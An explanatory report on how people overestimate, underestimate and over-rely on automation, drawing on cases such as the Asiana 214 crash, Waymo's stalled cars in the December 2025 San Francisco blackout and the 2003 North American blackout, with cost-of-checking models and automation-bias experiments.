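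5. At 500 feet, the speed had fallen to 137 knots, which was correct. But the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The speed went on falling.
6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were low and slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. Three seconds before the impact it was flying at 103 knots.

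At the fifth step, the speed reading matched the crew's false belief. A working autothrottle would also have brought the aircraft to 137 knots, so a pilot who glanced only at the speed had no reason to doubt that belief. To discover the error, he would have had to look at the thrust levers or the mode display, or watch the speed for a few more seconds.

The NTSB attributed the pilot's action to a "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". He didn't know that pulling back the levers in that mode would stop the autothrottle from controlling speed. The logic was also hard to learn, because speed control could depend on the timing of two switches that most people would associate with a display. The switches controlled the two flight directors, which show the pilots steering guidance. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed modes again and held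 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off for a visual approach and then turning one back on. The monitoring pilot followed this practice loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

Asiana argued that the crew's belief was reasonable and that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed after the pilot's action. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Boeing disagreed with Asiana and blamed the pilots' actions and their departure from procedure. The NTSB included the crew's errors in its statement of probable cause. It also listed the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

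Asiana's managers also had a part in this. Their policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on passenger flights. The NTSB thought that with more manual practice the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The aircraft did have a low-speed alert, but its designers had made it for cruising flight, and it was not suited to an approach. (Designers can also misjudge the people, as Boeing did when it assumed how pilots would respond to a fault on the 737 MAX.)

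Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. The idle engines and the steep descent were each a reason to abandon the landing at 500 feet, whatever the crew believed about the autothrottle. The pilots were also tired and busy, and the pilot flying was a trainee captain supervised by an instructor who was on his first flight in that role. The false belief gave the crew one less reason to watch the speed, but nobody can say whether they would have caught the error if they had been rested and less busy.

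Something similar could happen at the chlorine plant. Suppose a technician switches the dosing pump to manual to clean the analyser and forgets to switch it back. As long as the river water stays the same, the chlorine residual stays on target, just as it would in automatic. Then it rains, the residual falls, and nothing corrects the dose until somebody responds to the alarm.

### Drivers who treat assistance as self-driving

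Researchers have measured overestimation most directly among drivers. Many new cars offer partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control (holding a set speed and a distance from the car ahead) with lane centring (steering to stay in the lane). The driver still has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver's tasks can also change during a trip. On a sharp bend, for instance, lane centring may return steering to the driver while the car still controls its speed.

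The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 604 owners who regularly used one of three partially automated driving systems, none of which could safely replace a driver. About 200 users of each system responded between January and November 2021. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

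With 200 people in a group, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if the sample is perfectly random. The gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot could be. IIHS suspects that design and marketing partly explain the differences. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" suggests an airliner, while "Assist" suggests help. But the three groups also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't show how much a name matters.

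The survey also measured comfort, which is not quite the same as belief, since a driver may know the car's limits and decide to take the risk. Around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for this lockout, which is closer to mode confusion.

*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* summarises several other surveys that tested what drivers know. In one, only 42% of owners of cars with adaptive cruise control knew all three limitations they were asked about. In another, around 30% of 130 Volvo owners did not know that the system has difficulty with curves and roundabouts. A more recent study found that 47% of owners had misconceptions, such as believing that the system would have no trouble approaching a stationary vehicle. The questions differ too much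 to show a trend, but such gaps in knowledge are common among owners.

Most people have even less experience with fully driverless cars. Of 5,119 US adults in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Only one in twenty had ridden in one, so most opinions must rest on news, advertising and other people's stories. Knowledge seems to be improving. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports a J.D. Power study in which 58% of Americans correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but confidence in the technology did not rise.

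*Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 transport professionals, 30% of whom named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the main cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which records specialists' opinions of drivers and is therefore weaker evidence than a test of the drivers themselves.

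None of these percentages applies to a control room. Power dispatchers and water operators train on particular equipment, follow written procedures and can usually see which control loops are in manual. They also deal with far more modes than drivers, and with equipment at sites they may rarely visit, so they could be better or worse than car owners at judging what their automation does. To find out, a researcher could ask operators what a given controller will do next and compare their answers with what it does.

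Surveys that mention public infrastructure can also measure comfort rather than belief about what the automation does. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that US drivers had become more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains and less comfortable with robotaxis. This finding is useful to a transit agency, but a passenger can be comfortable on a driverless train without knowing whether an attendant is on board or what the control room does.

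### The people behind San Francisco's driverless cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and some stopped in the middle of junctions.

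Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above the usual number and answers took longer. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

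Employees can usually keep up with self-driving cars' requests for help because the requests come at different times. During a power cut, many cars need help at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each request help once every five minutes, or 160 requests a minute in total. If 70 employees take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 140 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute at first. Traffic starts to block even though nobody has made a mistake and no car has broken down.

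Waymo's actual remote staffing is uncertain. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing in March, says the company had 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That would be about one operator for every 43 cars. The county transportation authority's official summary of the same hearing (SFCTA, 2026) says Waymo declined to give the ratio.

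Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", a regulatory term for stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED and SFCTA both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but there were only 829 cars in the area, and one car could stop several times. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo says it would have to review each case by hand to be certain that every car needed help.

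According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car continuing "fully autonomously", but a car can meet that description after waiting for a person's permission. The company's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure is a poor measure of autonomy because it doesn't separate the crossings a person confirmed from those a car made alone. In terms of the four stages of a task, the car gathered the information, analysed it and carried out the action, but a person sometimes approved the choice.

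*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city had documented at least four cases in which emergency crews moved a car themselves, but Waymo knew of only two. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

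This shows that the cars relied on people whom passengers and other road users couldn't see. The filings only count stops and delays, so they don't show how many San Franciscans had thought the cars worked without such help. But information about the stops was hard to get. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo claimed its stoppage data were confidential. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still had no access to the location and duration of each stop. City planners could hardly judge how much the cars needed remote staff without that information.

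Waymo may also have misjudged its own system. It wrote that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". It has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. This raises the degree of automation and should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some of the crossings where cars used to request confirmation.

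### Automation that nobody notices

People underestimate automation partly because there is little to see when it works. When a relay clears a fault on a power line and the line reconnects, a household may notice only a flicker. Even during the British power cut of August 2019, people who lost power could not tell whether a machine, an engineer or a fallen tree was responsible.

The word "AI" adds to the confusion. Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it becomes routine. Reading handwritten postcodes was once an AI research problem, and now sorting machines do it. Most grid protection was never called AI. Someone who hears that AI does not control the power grid may therefore wrongly conclude that people make all the decisions. Broad definitions can easily cause the opposite mistake. CISA's definition covers ordinary industrial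 control programs, so a company could truthfully say that its pumps "use AI" without having changed anything.

Operators can underestimate how much a controller is correcting because its corrections keep the measured result steady. Suppose the chlorine plant's pump can deliver a dose of at most 4 milligrams per litre, and the river's chlorine demand rises slowly from 1 to 3. The controller raises the dose from 2 to 4, and the residual stays at 1. An operator who watches only the residual sees no change all month. When demand reaches 3.5, the pump is already at its limit and the residual drops to 0.5. The dose had been rising for weeks, so a good display would show the dose and the pump's limit next to the residual.

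Managers can also underestimate automation when they set budgets. They may think a control room is overstaffed because nothing seems to happen there, or cut maintenance on equipment that nobody has heard of. These examples show how underestimation can arise, but not how common it is.

### A forecast of an AI shutdown

Claims about AI in infrastructure often leave out how much the system is supposed to do on its own. In February 2026, the business and technology research company Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The AI would be part of a "cyber-physical system", which Gartner defines broadly enough to include industrial controls, connected sensors and robots.

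In Gartner's example, a badly configured predictive model in a power grid mistakes demand for instability and triggers unnecessary load shedding across whole regions or countries. This presupposes a very high degree of automation, in which the model can disconnect customers over a large area without a person's approval and no separate rule or device can stop it. An operator who accepted a bad forecast could also cause a blackout, but Gartner describes AI that can "autonomously shut down vital services".

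The example also depends on the claim that modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. The grids described earlier use conventional automatic generation control and economic dispatch for this, and the machine-learning forecasts in Texas go to staff. The dispatch agent on trial in Xinchang is closer to what Gartner describes, but it covers only part of one county's network. Gartner could be counting conventional controllers as AI. If so, its example needs no new technology, but its warning that even developers can't predict how a "black box" model will respond to small changes would not apply, because engineers can trace a conventional controller's rules.

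The announcement's only evidence is a possible mechanism and the opinion of a Gartner analyst, Wam Voster. It cites no incident, gives no data or probability, and does not explain how Gartner arrived at 2028, but it refers clients to a fuller report. The headline says that AI "will" cause a shutdown, while Voster says only that the next great infrastructure failure "may" come from a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal.

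The mechanism is believable, since a wrong setting can cause a large failure even without a learned model. Gartner's advice to test changes on a simulated copy of the system, and to be able to reverse them, would be sensible even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. The confident date is the weak part, because the event depends on how much authority utilities give to learned components, and the announcement doesn't estimate that.

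The forecast will also be hard to score. Gartner doesn't say whether one power station counts as "national critical infrastructure", how long a shutdown must last, or whether the deadline is the start or end of 2028. A checkable version might be that, before 31 December 2028, at least a million customers in a G20 country will lose power for an hour or more, and that an official investigation will find that a learned component issued the command without human approval.

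## What counts as overreliance

People over-rely on automation when they leave more to it without checking than the circumstances justify. A false belief about the automation can lead to this behavior, but the belief alone is not overreliance.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when the psychologist Parasuraman and the Honeywell researcher Riley described four ways people deal with automation.

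- **Use** is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is overreliance. It can lead operators to monitor badly or to make biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglecting or underusing automation, commonly because its alarms have gone off falsely.
- **Abuse** is what designers and managers do when they automate a job without due regard for how the people in it will perform. The operator's role then consists of whatever is left over.

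Abuse of automation can cause both misuse and disuse. Suppose a water company ends night shifts at 12 works and sends all their alarms to one operator. If that operator accepts readings unchecked, it may be because there is no time to check them. The company is relying too much on its automation, and the operator has little control over that.

Reliance means acting on an automated system's output, or leaving a task to the system, without checking independently. It becomes overreliance when it is greater than the system's reliability, the stakes and the effort of checking justify. Underreliance is the opposite mistake: rejecting or switching off automation that would have done better than the person. The same behaviour can therefore be sensible in one setting and reckless in another. A manager can reasonably accept software's forecast of next week's electricity bill without checking it, but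 nobody should let the same software control chlorine dosing unchecked.

### Trust, complacency, bias and dependence

Several other terms overlap with overreliance, and writers often use them interchangeably.

| Term | What it means | At the chlorine works |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude towards the automation | The operator feels confident in the analyser |
| Reliance | Acting on the automation without checking independently | The operator accepts a reading without testing a sample by hand |
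| Complacency | Monitoring less often than the system's reliability warrants | The operator looks at the chlorine display once a shift when once an hour is warranted |
| Automation bias | Following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it | No alarm has sounded, so the operator overlooks a hand test that shows too little chlorine |
| Dependence on automation | An organisation's inability to deliver its service safely without the automation | Nobody on the staff can dose by hand |

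Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) treats trust as an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. During an emergency, an operator may have to rely on an analyser they distrust. Procedure may also require operators to test samples even when they trust the analyser completely. So a questionnaire about trust can't establish how much people rely on a system.

Complacency and automation bias are both common forms of overreliance. Complacency concerns how often operators check the system, and automation bias concerns what they conclude from the information they have. A single case of automation bias is weak evidence of overreliance, because people apply the label only after they learn the system's advice was wrong, and following it may have been reasonable at the time.

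Dependence on automation can be justified. A power grid depends on its relays because nobody can clear a short circuit by hand in a tenth of a second. Heavy reliance can also create dependence over the years, as staff lose the skill to do the job themselves.

### When a check is worth its cost

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that judging an operator complacent requires first working out the optimal rate of checking. An operator with 20 displays cannot watch most of them at any given moment. If the operator misses a fault on one display while looking at another, that is evidence of complacency only if the operator should have been checking the first more often.

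A simple rule gives a first approximation. Check an output when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error, $L$ the loss if nobody catches it, and $c$ the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

Suppose the operator at the chlorine works can test a water sample by hand once a shift and compare the result with the analyser's reading. The test costs $20 in time and materials. It catches half the wrong readings, since some errors begin after the operator takes the sample. A wrong reading that nobody catches costs $200,000, mostly for flushing the pipes and supplying the town with other water.

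- If the analyser goes wrong on 1 shift in 1,000, the test is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $100. The operator should do it.
- If it goes wrong on 1 shift in 10,000, the test is worth $10. The operator should skip it.

The two sides are equal at 1 in 5,000.

An operator who skips the test when the analyser is wrong on 1 shift in 10,000 is relying on it sensibly, even though it will sometimes be wrong. With three shifts a day, one works can expect a wrong reading about every nine years, and 100 such works can expect about 11 a year. An investigator who looked only at those 11 shifts would find an unchecked analyser every time and might conclude that operators across the industry are careless. To show overreliance, the investigator would have to show that checking was worthwhile given what the operators could have known beforehand. Good outcomes don't show that skipping the test was sensible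 either, because an operator who wrongly skips it when the error rate is 1 in 1,000 will still get a correct reading on 999 shifts out of 1,000.

Checking doesn't remove the risk either. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a works has about one wrong reading a year, and the hand test misses half of them. Even an operator who tests every reading will miss an error roughly every two years, so the works needs another safeguard, such as the trip on the dosing pump. If every missed error would cause an overdose and the trip stops 99 in 100 of them, one overdose gets through about every 180 years.

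But the trip also cuts the average loss from a wrong reading to $2,000. The hand test is then worth $1, so under the rule, the works should stop doing it. That is the right decision if the trip works 99 times in 100. If the trip takes its measurement from the same faulty analyser, the works has given up a useful check for very little protection. Overrating a safeguard can therefore lead people to drop other checks for reasons that seem sound.

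### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats $p$ as known. But an analyser that fails on 1 shift in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 shifts, almost a year, without failing, so the operator can't tell from a year without failures which of the two answers above is right. $p$ also changes, for instance after a storm or a repair, and nobody will find out that it has risen unless someone checks.

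The chance of catching an error depends on how independent the check is. Checking a second screen that shows the same analyser's reading will catch a broken screen but not a broken analyser. A check can also be wrong and lead the operator to override a correct reading.

The loss is harder to price when people may be hurt, particularly as the people who drink the water don't decide how often the operator tests it. Regulators can reasonably require a minimum number of tests regardless of the calculation. Each check also takes time from the operator's other work, so the operator may be unable to do 20 checks even if each is worthwhile on its own.

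The rule also treats each output separately, whereas broken equipment usually stays broken. Then it is more useful to ask how often to check. Suppose silent failures occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, each undetected hour of failure costs $\ell$, and a check always finds the failure. With a check every $T$ hours, a failure lasts $T/2$ hours on average before somebody finds it. The cost per hour is

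$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda \ell T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda \ell}}$$

If a check costs $20, the equipment fails once every 1,000 hours, and a failure costs $1,000 an hour until a check finds it, the best interval between checks is about 6.3 hours. If the equipment becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval grows only tenfold, to 63 hours, so an operator who checks a hundredth as often is checking too rarely.

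Researchers have calculated such optima for people in experiments. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the ways in which participants in a flight simulation divided their attention between several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which contradicts the formula above. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way than the others. The conflict between the optima suggests that the "right" rate depends on which costs the analyst includes, so anyone who accuses an operator of complacency should be able to state those costs.

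### Alarms that people ignore

Underreliance gets less attention, partly because accident reports don't cover controllers that would have worked but were switched off. It can still be expensive. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them.

False alarms are a common reason operators stop relying on automation. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a chlorine works has a real overdose on 2 days a year, and its alarm sounds on 95% of those days and 5% of the others. That makes about 20 alarms a year, of which about 18 are false.

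An operator who has answered a long run of false alarms may start to silence new ones without reading them. By the checking rule, this is a bad mistake. Each alarm has about a 1 in 10 chance of being real, so with the earlier figures a $20 check is worth around $10,000. The calculation is less clear in a control room with hundreds of alarms a day, where answering one means missing another.

Making the alarm less sensitive can then improve safety. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the alarm detects 80% of overdoses and sounds falsely on 1% of other days. The operator now gets about five alarms a year, nearly a third of them real. If the operator answered only half of the old alarms but answers all of the new ones, the number of overdoses caught rises from about 0.95 to 1.6 a year. An operator who already answered every alarm would catch more with the old setting, about 1.9 a year.

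### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the U.S. cost. The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control-room software normally sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a measurement passed a limit. That afternoon, the alarm program stalled while processing one event. New data queued behind that event, and the program issued no more alarms.

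| Time | What happened | What the operators had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives; the program stalls soon afterwards | Silence |
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line trips and reconnects | A call at 14:32 from AEP, the utility at the other end of the line |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Slow screens and, on several paper charts, flat lines |
| 15:05 | A second 345-kilovolt line hits a tree and trips | Correct data on the system's screens, if they looked for it |
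| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it | No word from the computer staff |
| 15:32 | A third line hits a tree and trips | A call at 15:36 from the regional coordinator about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 goes out for good | More calls; at 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff about the alarms |
| 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins | |

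FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition. Relying on alarms was reasonable in itself because, as the Task Force points out, nobody can watch everything on a power system at once. Nobody could fault the operators for missing the alarm failure at 14:14 either, because the software had no alert for it.

But the longer the silence lasted, the stronger the evidence that the alarm program had failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a control room normally gets 12 routine alarms an hour, arriving at random. The chance of none in half an hour is then $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. If the operators had initially put the chance that the alarm program was dead at 1 in 1,000, half an hour of silence should have raised it to nearly 30%. NERC, the council that oversaw the reliability of North America's grids, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout*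 (2004) that the actual operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the failure. NERC holds them partly responsible for the delay.

The call from AEP is better evidence of overreliance. AEP, a neighbouring utility, reported a line trip that FirstEnergy's alarms had not shown, and the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant without following up the discrepancy. A check was worthwhile on any plausible estimate of the risk, because the operator had a specific reason to doubt the alarms, the possible loss was enormous, and checking only meant looking at the breaker positions on another screen.

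FirstEnergy bore more responsibility than the operator. Its alarm program had failed before. When the servers failed, they automatically paged the computer staff, but nobody told the control room. After the restart, alarms were still not coming in, and nobody checked with the operators. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was at least as much abuse as misuse, since the operators' job depended on a program whose condition only other people could check.

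The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its own software for assessing the grid was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had turned off the software's automatic runs, scheduled every five minutes, to fix a fault and forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch.

Overreliance only partly explains the blackout. The Task Force also blamed untrimmed trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system and the coordinator's weak diagnostic tools. The line that tripped at 15:05 was carrying only 44% of its rated power, so no overload alarm would have warned of that trip in advance. With working alarms, operators would have learned of each loss as it happened and had about an hour to act after a tree first put a FirstEnergy line out of service that afternoon.

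### Norman's objection: the feedback is at fault

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that too little feedback from automation causes accidents that people wrongly blame on too much automation. He would therefore see an alarm program that can fail silently as a feedback problem.

One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine a first officer flying by hand instead. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have looked for the reason. The captain hands over control in both cases, but only the first officer keeps him informed.

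Norman also describes a crash that automation didn't cause. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after coming in too low. The first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated, because this captain rarely answered him even when well. In a simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

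The objection is largely right about causes, and it fits the checking rule because good feedback makes checks cheaper. If the chlorine controller displayed a clear trend of its own corrections, a check might cost $1 instead of $20, and it would be worth making even when only 1 output in 10,000 is wrong. Bad feedback can make the same check so slow or difficult that skipping it is sensible. Accident investigators should therefore examine what the display made easy to see before they criticise the operator.

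Feedback doesn't solve every problem, though. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm to tell them that their alarms had failed, which supports Norman. But they also discounted phone calls from people who described what was wrong, which is the sort of conversation he recommends. Adding more warnings isn't a safe remedy either, and Norman himself criticises the overuse of alarms. In some cases the right answer is less automation, and he allows for that too. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman recalled arguing that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because its supervisors would become complacent, which is quite close to the view he is often cited against.

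### Dekker and Hollnagel's objection: complacency explains nothing

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to the word "complacency". They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe.

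The psychologist John Flach parodied circular reasoning about complacency in an exchange that Dekker (2015) repeats in *The danger of losing situation awareness*. In the exchange, an operator loses situation awareness because of complacency, and the proof of complacency is that the operator lost awareness.

In the 2003 investigation, the Task Force files the alarm failure under "Inadequate Situational Awareness". On its own, that phrase only restates that the operators didn't know what was going on. A more useful explanation is that the alarm program stalled, pages went to the wrong people, and an operator dismissed a call.

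Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports such concepts. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence can disprove claims about them. Their reply answers the general charge fairly well, but it is weaker on complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, because complacency isn't one of the three concepts it defends.

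Moray and Inagaki's demand for an optimal rate of checking is a better way to avoid the circular reasoning. A researcher can set the warranted rate before anything goes wrong, record how often the operator checks, and compare the two. An operator who checked often enough and still missed the fault was not complacent, so a claim of complacency can be proved wrong. Dekker cites Moray and Inagaki as having shown complacency to be "nonsense", but a concept can be meaningful even if it is difficult to measure.

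Neither side has conceded. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise their field for treating people as components of a work system. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the field and says the reply to the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked" it. That gives the reply too much credit, because it mostly defends other concepts.

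Dekker and Hollnagel proposed studying how people perform and making fewer inferences about their states of mind. The definition of overreliance mostly fits that proposal, because it compares what somebody did with what the circumstances justified and needs no theory of what they were feeling, though it does need estimates of reliability, loss and cost. In an accident report, calling an operator complacent without estimating how often they should have checked expresses an opinion of that person but does not explain the accident.

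## What experiments show about operators and automation

Operators with good automation usually do better than operators without it. But they may cope worse when it fails, and the more it had been doing, the worse they may cope. Researchers call this claim the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe it as a trade-off. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine performance and reduces workload, but performance suffers more when the automation fails, because operators have lost some of their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the system is doing.

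If the effect is real, it adds a cost that a plant's everyday results don't show. More automation can still be worthwhile. Suppose it saves the chlorine works $50 a shift but makes each failure cost $20,000 more, because the operator takes longer to get the dose right by hand. The extra automation still pays if it fails on fewer than about 1 shift in 400. A designer therefore needs to know how large the effect is, but researchers have mostly tested whether it exists.

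### Eighteen experiments combined

Wickens and colleagues base the claim on a meta-analysis (a joint analysis of separate experiments) that three of them published with another researcher in 2014. It covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Some experimenters had measured the time to find a fault and others the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers converted all the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance. If the difference in performance between two conditions wasn't statistically significant, they counted it as a tie. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. The usual version that allows for ties is

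$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_a N_p}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with better performance, and $D$ is the number in which it went with worse performance. $N_a$ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and $N_p$ is the number that differ in performance. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and performance is equal at the two higher degrees and worse at the lowest. Then $\tau = 2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or about 0.82. A perfect match between the two rankings gives 1, and a perfect reversal gives −1.

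| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

There is good evidence that more automation improves routine performance, but weaker evidence that it worsens performance after a breakdown. In five of the nine experiments that measured this, people with more automation did worse after a breakdown. Three showed practically no relationship, and in one, people with more automation did better. The probability of an average this negative arising by chance was 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

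Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute both count as −1 if both are statistically significant. An average of −0.34 therefore doesn't mean that people did 34% worse, and a designer can't use it to estimate how much longer a crew would take to recover.

### A planted wrong diagnosis

In one of the 18 experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until something broke. The student then had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

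The experimenters split the students into four groups of 14. One group had no help, and the other three had software that diagnosed each fault. One of these three got only the diagnosis, one also got a list of actions to take, and one had software that carried out the actions once the student approved.

Everyone began with a 40-minute block of manual work. The three software groups then used their software for three blocks and went back to manual work for the last one. The software diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th incorrectly. The students knew that it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

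Eighteen of the 42 students with software (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without software identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't particularly hard to identify.

Even so, the students with software made fewer mistakes overall. Students without it got about 91% of their diagnoses right, which means they averaged between one and two errors in 19 faults. Students with it made almost no errors in the first 18, and 43% of them got the last one wrong. If people always followed 43% of the software's wrong diagnoses, they would do better without it only if it was wrong more than about one time in five. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and the software would look much worse if it tended to fail on the most dangerous faults.

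The degree of automation made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six did when the software gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed actions, and five when it also carried them out. But the groups were far too small to settle the question. An experiment would need about 185 people per group to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 36% from one of 50%.

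Of the 18 students who followed the software's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after each student decided whether to follow a wrong diagnosis from the software, and asked what the student had checked and seen. Some of those who followed the software had not checked enough, some had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, and some had noticed the contradiction and sided with the software anyway. A log showing that an operator opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence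 that the operator checked the diagnosis.

The first experiment showed only a faint lumberjack effect. In the last block, without the software, every group diagnosed faults at least as well as at the start. The only decline was in manual control. Students whose software had controlled the plant for them did slightly worse than before, while those who had controlled it by hand throughout kept the oxygen in range for longer. Practice alone could probably explain this difference.

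That result also weakens the 2014 meta-analysis's more specific claim that the danger rises sharply once software moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. In one of them, the life-support experiment, the decline appeared only when the software also carried out the actions.

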